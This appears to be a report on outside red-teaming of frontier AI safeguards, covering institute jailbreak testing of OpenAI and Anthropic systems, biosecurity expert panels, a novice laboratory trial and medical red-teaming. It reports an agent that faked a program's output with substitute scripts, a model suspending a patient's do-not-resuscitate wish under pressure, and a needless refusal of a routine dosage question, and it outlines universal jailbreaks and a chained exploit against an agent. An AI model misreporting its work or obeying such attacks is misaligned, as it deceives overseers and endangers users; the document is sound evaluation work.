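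The institute's team included specialists in attacking AI systems and specialists in biosecurity. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Each time they attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and they attacked again. The institute and OpenAI met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special configurations so the institute could follow up on its findings.

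Early rounds used o3, an older model, with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. This overlap would make sense if the two products shared many of their safeguards. It also means that testing an old model can find problems in a new one before its release.

During the collaboration, the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. It also used the institute's universal jailbreaks as a test set for improving its monitoring. Some flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without passing through the moderation system. Testers found these by examining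 the product from end to end. Testing the classifier alone would have missed them because the material never reached it.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This is plausible, but it depends on the bans, which were off for the institute. The institute's own statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that in-depth access and non-public details of the safeguards helped its testing, but gives no results.

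Fixing the flaws that testers find also makes the results harder to interpret. As ailabwatch points out, once OpenAI had fixed those flaws, nobody could say how hard the next one would be to find. Finding out requires another round of testing. The time it takes to find a flaw is a more useful measure here than the number of flaws. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one, and more than seven hours on the other. The institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

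The pattern continued in 2026, when UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. DigitalToday reports that this took about six hours, and that OpenAI issued a patch but a configuration problem prevented a final check of the fix. The improvements of 2025 were in biology, where UK AISI generally finds safeguards strongest, so this result doesn't show that they had disappeared.

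### Anthropic's work with both institutes

Anthropic gave similar access to UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two bodies tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says they received model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so that they could work up to the complete system in stages. They also received descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses, the detailed content policy and the classifiers' scores during testing.

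The testers found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after, and Anthropic patched several. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. This is perhaps the best argument for letting outsiders test prototypes, since a company can redesign a safeguard more easily before customers depend on it. Anthropic doesn't give the number of weaknesses or any measurements from before and after the repairs, so its account is better evidence that the testers found real problems than of how much safer the product became.

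### What the unguarded access contributed

CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows how much skilled testers can find in a working product. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

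The vulnerabilities at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. OpenAI attributes this misjudgment to CAISI, while CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes it to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI then combined the vulnerabilities with a weakness in the AI agent itself to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI needed an unguarded model. The work depended on knowledge of both conventional computer security and AI, early familiarity with the system, and the persistence to return to a finding that had looked useless.

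CAISI's work is hard to compare with UK AISI's, partly because CAISI looked for ways to attack a user of the product, while UK AISI looked for ways to get dangerous biological information from it. UK AISI also had policy documents, the monitors' reasoning, weekly meetings and months of time, along with the unguarded models. OpenAI says in its safety report that the monitors' reasoning and the policy text in particular made vulnerabilities easier to find. To isolate the effect of switching off safeguards, a developer would have to give two equally skilled teams the same hours and documents, and let only one team switch safeguards off. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports such an experiment.

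On current evidence, unguarded access probably matters most for measuring a single layer of safeguards, scoring the answers that get through, and saving expert time. It seems to matter less for discovering serious flaws. For example, testers found the configuration flaws at OpenAI by testing the assembled product.

A developer could object that the testers had advantages that no attacker has, so their successes exaggerate the danger. OpenAI itself says that the institute's access exposed certain failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach. The objection is a good reason not to use such results to estimate how often attackers succeed, but a weaker reason to ignore the flaws, which were in OpenAI's safeguards however the institute found them. Although attackers lack the testers' inside information, they outnumber the testers and have no deadline.

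Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be at least as competent and well equipped as the novices the safeguards are meant to stop, so that the time the testers need is a cautious estimate of the time a novice would need. If privileged testers fail, an ordinary attacker will probably fail too, but their success doesn't show that an ordinary attacker would succeed. When testers succeed with some safeguards off, developers should therefore fix the weakness, then test again with every safeguard on and no inside help.

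OpenAI ran tests closer to that second kind on ChatGPT Agent. Sixteen red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs used a pre-release version of the web product, with early versions of its safeguards, and made 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the product over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. In a pass-or-fail test, these would count as successes for the defence, although each leaves an attacker with fewer layers to beat. FAR.AI also warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

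## What national security experts find

Once red-teamers get a forbidden answer out of a model, someone has to judge whether it is dangerous, and a tester without expertise in the subject would probably count too many answers as dangerous. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biology to look for jailbreaks in its API, the interface software developers use. OpenAI reports that they worked for about 380 hours in total and submitted 46 potential jailbreaks. Most of these had produced some biological content that the company's policy forbids, but OpenAI thought only three had produced anything specific and actionable enough to help someone develop a weapon.

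### What an expert can judge

Most basically, an expert can tell whether an answer is correct. Models write just as fluently when they are wrong, and they sometimes hide a failure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a test in which SecureBio asked the agent to use a biological design program. The agent could not get the program to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Someone who had never used the program might have recorded the test as a success.

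Experts also know which steps usually stop people. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI write test questions about it. Some of the answers are familiar only to people who work in the field, and others only to people who have tried the procedure. A model that can work out why a method keeps failing may remove the real obstacle for a novice, whereas one that only recites the textbook method adds little to what a library offers.

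The obstacle to an attack differs by field. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak as saying that materials are less of a barrier to biological threats than to nuclear and radiological ones, so security in biology depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. If he is right, an accurate answer about biology is more worrying than an equally accurate one about a nuclear bomb, because the bomb's fuel is nearly impossible to get. In cybersecurity there may be no physical obstacle, since a model with the right tools can carry out an attack itself.

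Finally, experts know the open literature well enough to see whether an answer goes beyond it, while a layperson could easily mistake a good literature review for a new design. OpenAI asked biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, to test whether ChatGPT Agent without its safeguards could help design new biological threats. The model was good at combining published work, but the experts found no significant uplift over existing resources in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of their sessions "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

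### Anthropic's biosecurity and nuclear exercises

In 2023, Anthropic taught biosecurity experts to jailbreak its model. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) explains that the company and the experts first worked out which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurately and how often the model would have to answer to pose a danger. Causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

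The experts found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though this was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas they studied. Larger models seemed more capable, and Anthropic thought access to tools could make them more capable still. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up efforts to misuse biology, compared with the internet alone, and could let people do things they otherwise couldn't. Both effects were probably small at the time, but Anthropic believed they were growing quickly and that the risks might become real within two to three years.

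In response to the exercise, Anthropic adjusted the model's training so that the model could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and added classifiers that make it harder to collect a long series of expert-level answers. It also worked with the experts to develop quantitative tests, which are meant to let a developer check later models repeatedly without another 150 hours of specialists' time.

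Anthropic based its conclusion about uplift on judgement rather than measurement, and listed a comparison of a model with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. It also kept the details secret, which is reasonable for this subject, so outsiders cannot tell how often "sometimes" was. Still, the estimate of two to three years was a good prediction of what developers would soon worry about. In July 2025, two years later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a "High" rating in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm.

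Much of the knowledge needed to grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons is classified, so a company cannot simply hire outside academics and publish the results. Anthropic has instead worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists began red-teaming Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with the agency, that tries to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. This arrangement makes sense because the government can judge an answer without teaching the developer how to build a weapon. However, the public has less information about this testing than about testing in biology, where independent scientists can at least debate the methods.

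### Expert probing at OpenAI

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test in which OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer written questions about biological threats using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that it had trained to answer without refusing. Random assignment allows a test like this to show how much each aid changes people's written answers. Probing by subject-matter experts has no such comparison group and relies on the experts' own estimates.

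OpenAI asked seven experts with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to each spend three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent. Some tasks required the agent to take actions, such as operating biological design software, while others required only knowledge, such as the details of a procedure or the likely reason an experiment had gone wrong.

The experts then filled in a survey about how well the agent had completed the tasks, their general impression of it, how much it would help users at different levels, and how it compared with other models and resources they knew. According to OpenAI, they also noted where the model gave useful help with a particular step and where it only summarised. This detail probably helps developers more than the overall score does, because it shows which kinds of answer the safeguards most need to block.

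The experts gave the agent an average of about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how successfully it completed the tasks they attempted. This score does not measure uplift. The experts thought the agent came close to a subject-matter expert on questions of knowledge. It did worse on tasks that required action, where it sometimes gave incomplete responses or ran into technical glitches.

OpenAI describes the experts' views on uplift but gives no figures. The experts thought the agent could help a great deal, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and critical judgement, because the model got some details wrong, and these errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even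 for a semi-experienced person. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the 7.7 average. The panel spent only 21 to 35 hours on the agent in total. If each expert gave one overall score, one expert scoring the agent three points lower would have reduced the average by about 0.4. The experts also chose their own tasks, so another panel with harder scenarios might have given the same agent a 6. Finally, experts can judge how much a model helped them, but they can only predict how much it would help a novice, and they may not remember what they found difficult about a technique they have known for twenty years.

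SecureBio's work on the same product was more structured. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version. Two of its virologists, with six and ten years of hands-on experience with dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours red-teaming it. They noticed that the agent gave better citations than earlier models, including to obscure publications, and could handle several connected requests at once. On ten very hard questions that mainly required searching the literature, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. This somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 typically got wrong. The agent also appeared to change during the test period. On some later questions, it answered after one short burst of reasoning, without its usual long searches, and did worse than o3.

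OpenAI has written that it ran the same kind of expert panel for GPT-5 and shared it in the system cards for both launches. However, the GPT-5 card doesn't list a panel among its biological evaluations, so it has no score to compare with the 7.7. It does include SecureBio's results for the model with and without its refusal training. The scores on four sets of difficult biology questions were as follows:

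| Test | GPT-5 | Helpful-only GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 37.7% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% | 32.4% |
| "World-class" biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | not given |

Both versions of the model comfortably outscored the human experts, even though the experts answered questions chosen to suit their specialities. Surprisingly, the helpful-only version did worse than the ordinary one on three of the four tests, by almost 11 points in one case. The questions rarely triggered refusals, so refusals did little to lower the ordinary model's scores. The two versions were dated 13 July and 26 July, and some of the gap may come from other differences between them. Whatever the cause, an expert who tests only the helpful-only version could underestimate what the product can do.

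On longer and more openly hazardous tasks, the ordinary GPT-5 refused every prompt. SecureBio judged the helpful-only version about as capable as the helpful-only o3.

OpenAI also used national security experts to compare models with their guardrails in place. It recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement and had them try to plan violent attacks with GPT-5 and o3 side by side, without telling them which was which. They judged GPT-5 safer in 65% of comparisons. Hiding the models' names is a sensible precaution that an expert panel testing a single new model can't take. The ratings don't show whether GPT-5 was less able to help plan attacks or only gave less help, but OpenAI attributed the difference to the level of detail in the answers and to new safety training.

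### Expert tests in 2026

In 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the version that OpenAI described as representative of the one it would launch, and for a "railfree" (helpful-only) version of the same snapshot. This design is better than the one for GPT-5 because a difference between the two scores can no longer come from testing snapshots of different ages. It can still come from side effects of the training that removed the refusals.

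Other companies give outside experts different versions of their models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2025 that Google had let outside groups, which it did not name, test Gemini 2.5 Pro through its API with the safety filters off. The groups covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other subjects. Google's own experts then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. The model still had its refusal training, so the groups had less access than SecureBio had at OpenAI. xAI told the institute that it had given outside testers a helpful-only or base model, but did not name them either. Anthropic's influence-campaign test of the helpful-only Claude Opus 5 measured what the model could do by itself, not how useful experts found it.

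The clearest change between 2025 and 2026 was in cybersecurity. In August 2025, the security company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, reported that GPT-5 had solved 17 of the company's 18 easy hacking challenges, 8 of its 14 medium ones and none of its 4 hard ones. A general tester could have counted those successes, since each challenge ends with the capture of a secret piece of text, but the experts also assessed what the results meant for real attacks. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, because it could not automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or find the kind of flaws that matter in practice.

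Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

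OpenAI based this verdict on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. That score could partly reflect answers the model had seen in training, so OpenAI built a private test from recently disclosed flaws. Astra found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known were there. In the expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined several to escape the browser's isolation and run commands on the underlying computer.

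Any safeguards that were on during these tests did not stop Astra from doing the work. The result is much easier to check than a biologist's rating. OpenAI has been reporting the two zero-days to the people who maintain the software, who can check whether the flaws are real. Checking a prediction about novices and viruses that way would require putting novices in a laboratory.

### A trial with real novices

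In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report on a trial that did this. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

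Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no other training. The researchers set goals without giving instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

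The main outcome Hong and colleagues registered in advance was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models and five without them did so. That was far fewer than Hong and colleagues had assumed when they planned the size of the trial, and far fewer than specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast in a separate survey.

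| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The trial doesn't rule out that models help. It had nine successes in total, so chance could easily have hidden a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.25. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does contradict the forecast that about a quarter of novices with models would finish, which would have been about 21 people instead of 4.

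The other results slightly favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step in 21 of the 22 cases.

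To use these partial successes, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is about an 85% probability that language models help at all, and a benefit of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered outcome. It is still probably the best available estimate of how much language models of that generation helped novices in a laboratory.

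The models were ordinary Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models of the time, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with their safety classifiers switched off. They presumably kept their refusal training, so a helpful-only model might have helped more. But refusals are unlikely to explain most of the result, because the participants' main complaints were about other things.

### Why ratings and results can differ

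OpenAI's panel thought ChatGPT Agent's knowledge was close to an expert's, while novices with similar models barely did better than novices without. Part of the explanation is that an expert corrects a model's errors, often without noticing. Let *e* be the share of instructions that a model gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the user catches and fixes, and *n* the number of instructions in a procedure. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the work, the chance that the user ends up with a correct procedure is

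(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

If a model gives ten instructions, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, an expert who catches four out of five errors has an 82% chance of ending up with a correct procedure, compared with 35% for a novice who catches none. This assumes that both ask the model the same questions, though the novice would probably ask worse ones.

The novice also has to carry out the procedure. If they perform each step properly 80% of the time, their chance of success falls from 35% to just under 4%. With instructions from the internet that are right 85% of the time, rather than the model's 90%, their chance would be about 2%. The model nearly doubles the novice's chances, but in a trial with 77 people in each group that would mean about three successes against one or two. These figures are invented, and real people can retry a failed step, as the participants did, but the example shows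 how an expert could rightly praise a model that makes almost no visible difference to the number of novices who finish.

The trial provides some evidence for each part of this explanation. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Many also underused the models. For example, 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although the work includes judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold an instrument, which is hard to learn from text.

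Participants' opinions also changed between the second week and the eighth. Those with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. This casts some doubt on the judgments of expert panels, whose members spend an afternoon with a model and never have to make its advice work in a lab.

A study of novices working at a computer supports the same conclusion. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, worked with SecureBio and university researchers to test whether models help non-experts with biosecurity problems that need no laboratory. Non-experts with models consistently beat those with only the internet, and beat trained experts on several tests. Refusals did not appear to make a meaningful difference. The models alone often scored higher than the people using them, which suggests that novices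 were not making full use of the models even before any laboratory work began.

Still, the trial is consistent with the judgments of OpenAI's panel. The panel expected the greatest benefit for people who already had laboratory experience, and Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded them. The panel also said that beginners would still need practical skills and that the model's mistakes could set people back by months, which is roughly what happened. The specialists who predicted poorly were those who estimated how many novices would finish. Experts seem to be better at describing what a model lacks than at predicting how often its users will succeed.

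The trial also does not show the worst that could happen, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it for that purpose. A real attacker might have more time than a few hours a day, bring in someone with experience, and use better tools than a chat window. The trial's models are also more than a year old. Novices with the models of late 2026 might do considerably better, though the trial does not show by how much. On the other hand, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to find premises, obtain materials or put the whole process together.

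A small study can yield more information if an expert watches the novices work and helps them when they get stuck. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave volunteers a written procedure, with or without ChatGPT o1, and kept them apart. When a volunteer got stuck, an expert offered help, for instance with writing a better question for the model, and the volunteer carried on. This let the researchers observe later steps that a volunteer who failed early in an ordinary trial would never have reached. But the final success rate doesn't measure what a novice could achieve without an expert's help.

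Laboratory trials are too slow to replace expert ratings. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, whereas a developer usually wants an answer in the few weeks before a release. But developers could ask experts to replace verbal ratings of a model's uplift to novices with predictions that can be checked later. For example, an expert could estimate what share of novices would complete a specified, harmless laboratory task with and without the model. A trial could then show which experts, and which kinds of question, deserve the most weight in future assessments.

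## What clinicians find

Biosecurity experts usually test a model with a malicious user in mind, but clinicians worry more about a patient or doctor who asks an honest question and gets a wrong, biased or overconfident answer. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop whose organisers told participants to assume that the user meant well. One team uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. The model had not refused anything, so the team would probably have learned little more from a version without guardrails.

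Chatbots refuse few ordinary medical questions. For a study published in BMJ Open in 2026, researchers asked five popular chatbots a total of 250 health questions. The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* reports that about half of the answers were problematic and only two were refusals, both from Meta AI. Without refusals, the chatbots would have answered at most two more questions. By contrast, gpt-oss refused every question in one biological weapons test. Safeguards may also change medical answers in subtler ways, such as by adding advice to see a doctor, but most of the errors clinicians look for are already visible in the public product.

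### Errors in ordinary answers

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) reports on one of the first red-teaming events in medicine. Its 80 participants included clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. They worked in mixed teams and wrote 376 prompts based on realistic tasks, such as summarising a patient's notes or recommending a treatment. The organisers wanted difficult prompts but ruled out commands that nobody would use in real medical care, such as telling the model it is a racist doctor. The researchers used the ordinary ChatGPT interface and OpenAI's API, so the safeguards were on.

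The researchers ran every prompt through the late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access, and later through GPT-4o. Six students with medical training checked the 1,504 responses and judged 20.1% of them inappropriate. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, at 25.8%, and GPT-4 the lowest, at 16.5%. The newer GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4, at 20.4%.

About half of the inappropriate responses contained inaccurate or invented information, and a third showed bias. Nearly a quarter, or about 5% of all responses, included advice that could harm a patient, and a tenth had privacy problems. Some responses had more than one of these problems.

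Many of the errors were hard to spot. When a user asked for scientific references, GPT-4 gave three real papers, none of which supported its recommendations. Some biases appeared only when the researchers changed the patient's race and nothing else in the prompt, so a doctor who asked about one patient would have had no reason to notice them. For example, the models' plans for patients who had fallen included pain management if the patient was White but not if the patient was Black.

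The models also gave in to pressure. In one conversation, GPT-3.5 played an oncologist whose 89-year-old patient had asked not to be resuscitated. A user posing as the patient's child threatened to sue the hospital, and the model agreed to suspend the patient's decision for the night. A safeguard against dangerous requests would probably miss this, because the request came from a worried relative and the answer sounded compassionate.

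These results are for old models, and the teams were trying to make ChatGPT fail, so the 20.1% doesn't estimate how often it fails in everyday use. Upgrading didn't reliably fix the errors. On 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate response and at least one newer version did not. Each version answered each prompt only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

Among newer studies, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in method, and it was also led by physicians. The researchers asked four chatbots the same 222 questions that people might type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. They collected nearly all the answers from the chatbots' public websites between September and December 2024, so the safeguards were on. Doctors then rated the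 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | between Claude and Llama |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The most common problem was failing to ask about the patient's history before answering. Several chatbot answers recommended water for constipated or congested children without first asking their age, as a doctor would, although water can kill a young infant. Only one doctor rated each answer, so the percentages depend on individual judgement, but failing to ask about age is a clear error regardless of who rates it.

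The BMJ Open study is more recent, but its researchers also tested chatbots with safeguards on, using the free public versions from February 2025. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* reports that two experts rated every answer and found nearly 20% of them highly problematic. The rate was 32% for open-ended questions and 7% for closed ones. The researchers worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misleading answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that they acknowledge this may have overstated the problem.

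In September 2026, *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* reported that 28 of 300 chatbot answers about diabetic nerve pain (9.3%) were unsafe or potentially unsafe. Only six of the 28 were major problems. This study and the earlier ones used different questions and different standards for a bad answer, so their results don't show that chatbots got worse in one year and better in the next.

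Red-teaming by experts also misses some of what happens when patients use a chatbot. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. Those who used a language model made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as online searches. The language model users often didn't know what information the model needed and struggled to separate its good recommendations from its bad ones. Like the novices in the virus trial, they got less out of the model than one would expect from its test scores.

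### The military medicine pilot

Of these exercises, the one with the most participants was a US Defense Department pilot in 2024. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran it through its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence conducted the tests. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. According to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, they compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and advising people through a medical chatbot.

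The participants produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, or roughly four each. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many responses they checked, how many findings were duplicates and how serious they were. Four findings would be alarming if a participant had made ten attempts, but perhaps not if they had made a thousand. The benchmark datasets that the department expected to build from the exercise may be a more lasting product. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) says the department wanted them for evaluating future vendors and tools.

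The department's announcements do not mention switching off any safeguards. The safeguards were probably on, because the exercise was meant to assess products that military clinics might use. Humane Intelligence ran three other large public exercises at around the same time. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the models in those exercises as "aligned production models", meaning finished models with their safety training.

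### Where refusals still matter in medicine

Refusals leave clinicians with less to assess when a question concerns an overdose, self-harm or drug misuse, or when the model sends the user to a doctor without answering. Some of these refusals are mistakes. At the event Chang and colleagues describe, one participant asked GPT-4 what dose of mirtazapine, an antidepressant, to give a 92-year-old woman with insomnia and depression. The model refused. This is a routine question for a doctor, and the reviewers classed the refusal as inappropriate. *CLINIC* (2025), a set of tests for medical models, includes harmless questions with words such as "overdose" and "suicide" to check for mistaken refusals.

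Refusal rates can differ greatly between models. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* cites a test with 250 image-based neurosurgery exam questions, in which one model declined 102 and another attempted them all. Testing the first model without its guardrails could help show whether it had less knowledge of neurosurgery than the second.

Three main arguments support giving clinicians a version of the model without safeguards. First, some users will get past the refusals, and a clinician can judge whether the answers they would find are accurate. For a person who has decided to take two drugs together, a confident, wrong answer about the combination might be more dangerous than a refusal. Second, a company may want its model to answer dosage questions from doctors that it would refuse from the public, and it should know whether the answers are right before it relaxes the safeguard.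 Third, if the model has good knowledge of emergency care, the developer can train it to give emergency advice where it now only refuses.

The arguments for testing models without guardrails are weaker for requests about methods of suicide. No responsible developer would offer accurate answers to these requests, so measuring their accuracy precisely would change little, and it would create an information hazard. Whether models keep refusing matters more. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, finds that chatbots have generally handled such explicit requests well, but that users can get around the safeguards.

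No published medical red-teaming exercise appears to have given clinicians an unguarded model, so these benefits have been argued for but not demonstrated. OpenAI mentioned cybersecurity and biosafety when it described the outside groups that tested GPT-5 without safeguards. It lists its Global Physician Network among its advisory groups but does not mention giving the network a helpful-only model.

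Two studies come closer. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests models on high-risk medical questions and includes some base models without safety training, but human experts only helped select and validate the material, and an automated judge scored the answers. For *Beyond Simulations*, the makers of a mental health chatbot called Ash tested GPT-5 on self-harm requests with and without an added instruction emphasising safety. Even without the instruction, GPT-5 had OpenAI's own training, so it was still a guarded model. An automated judge scored these answers too.

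### One overdose question, two versions

Clinicians could learn from testing both a guarded and an unguarded version of the same model. Suppose a clinician asks each version, "How much paracetamol is too much?" A nurse, a worried parent or a suicidal teenager could ask this. The guarded version's reply does not include an amount. It contains a question about whether someone has taken too much, advice to get medical help straight away if so, and a crisis line number. The unguarded version's reply includes an amount and describes what an overdose does to the body.

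| | Guarded answer | Unguarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Shows that the model can give basic emergency advice, but not whether it knows the right amount | Shows whether the amount is right, and whether the model knows that someone can feel well after an overdose and still need urgent treatment |
| Tone | Shows whether a frightened or suicidal user would get a kind reply or a cold one | Shows only the tone of this version, which the training to comply may have changed |
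| Safe handling | Shows whether the product checks for an emergency and directs the user to help | Shows whether the model does this without its safeguards, but not whether the product does |

If the unguarded answer gives the wrong amount, the refusal concealed an error that the developer should correct before letting the model answer anyone, including doctors. If the answer is accurate but doesn't include a question about whether someone has taken an overdose, the clinician has learned that the model's knowledge is sound and that the product relies on its safeguards to add that question. It would be wrong to report that the product ignores suicidal users, because the guarded version did include the question.

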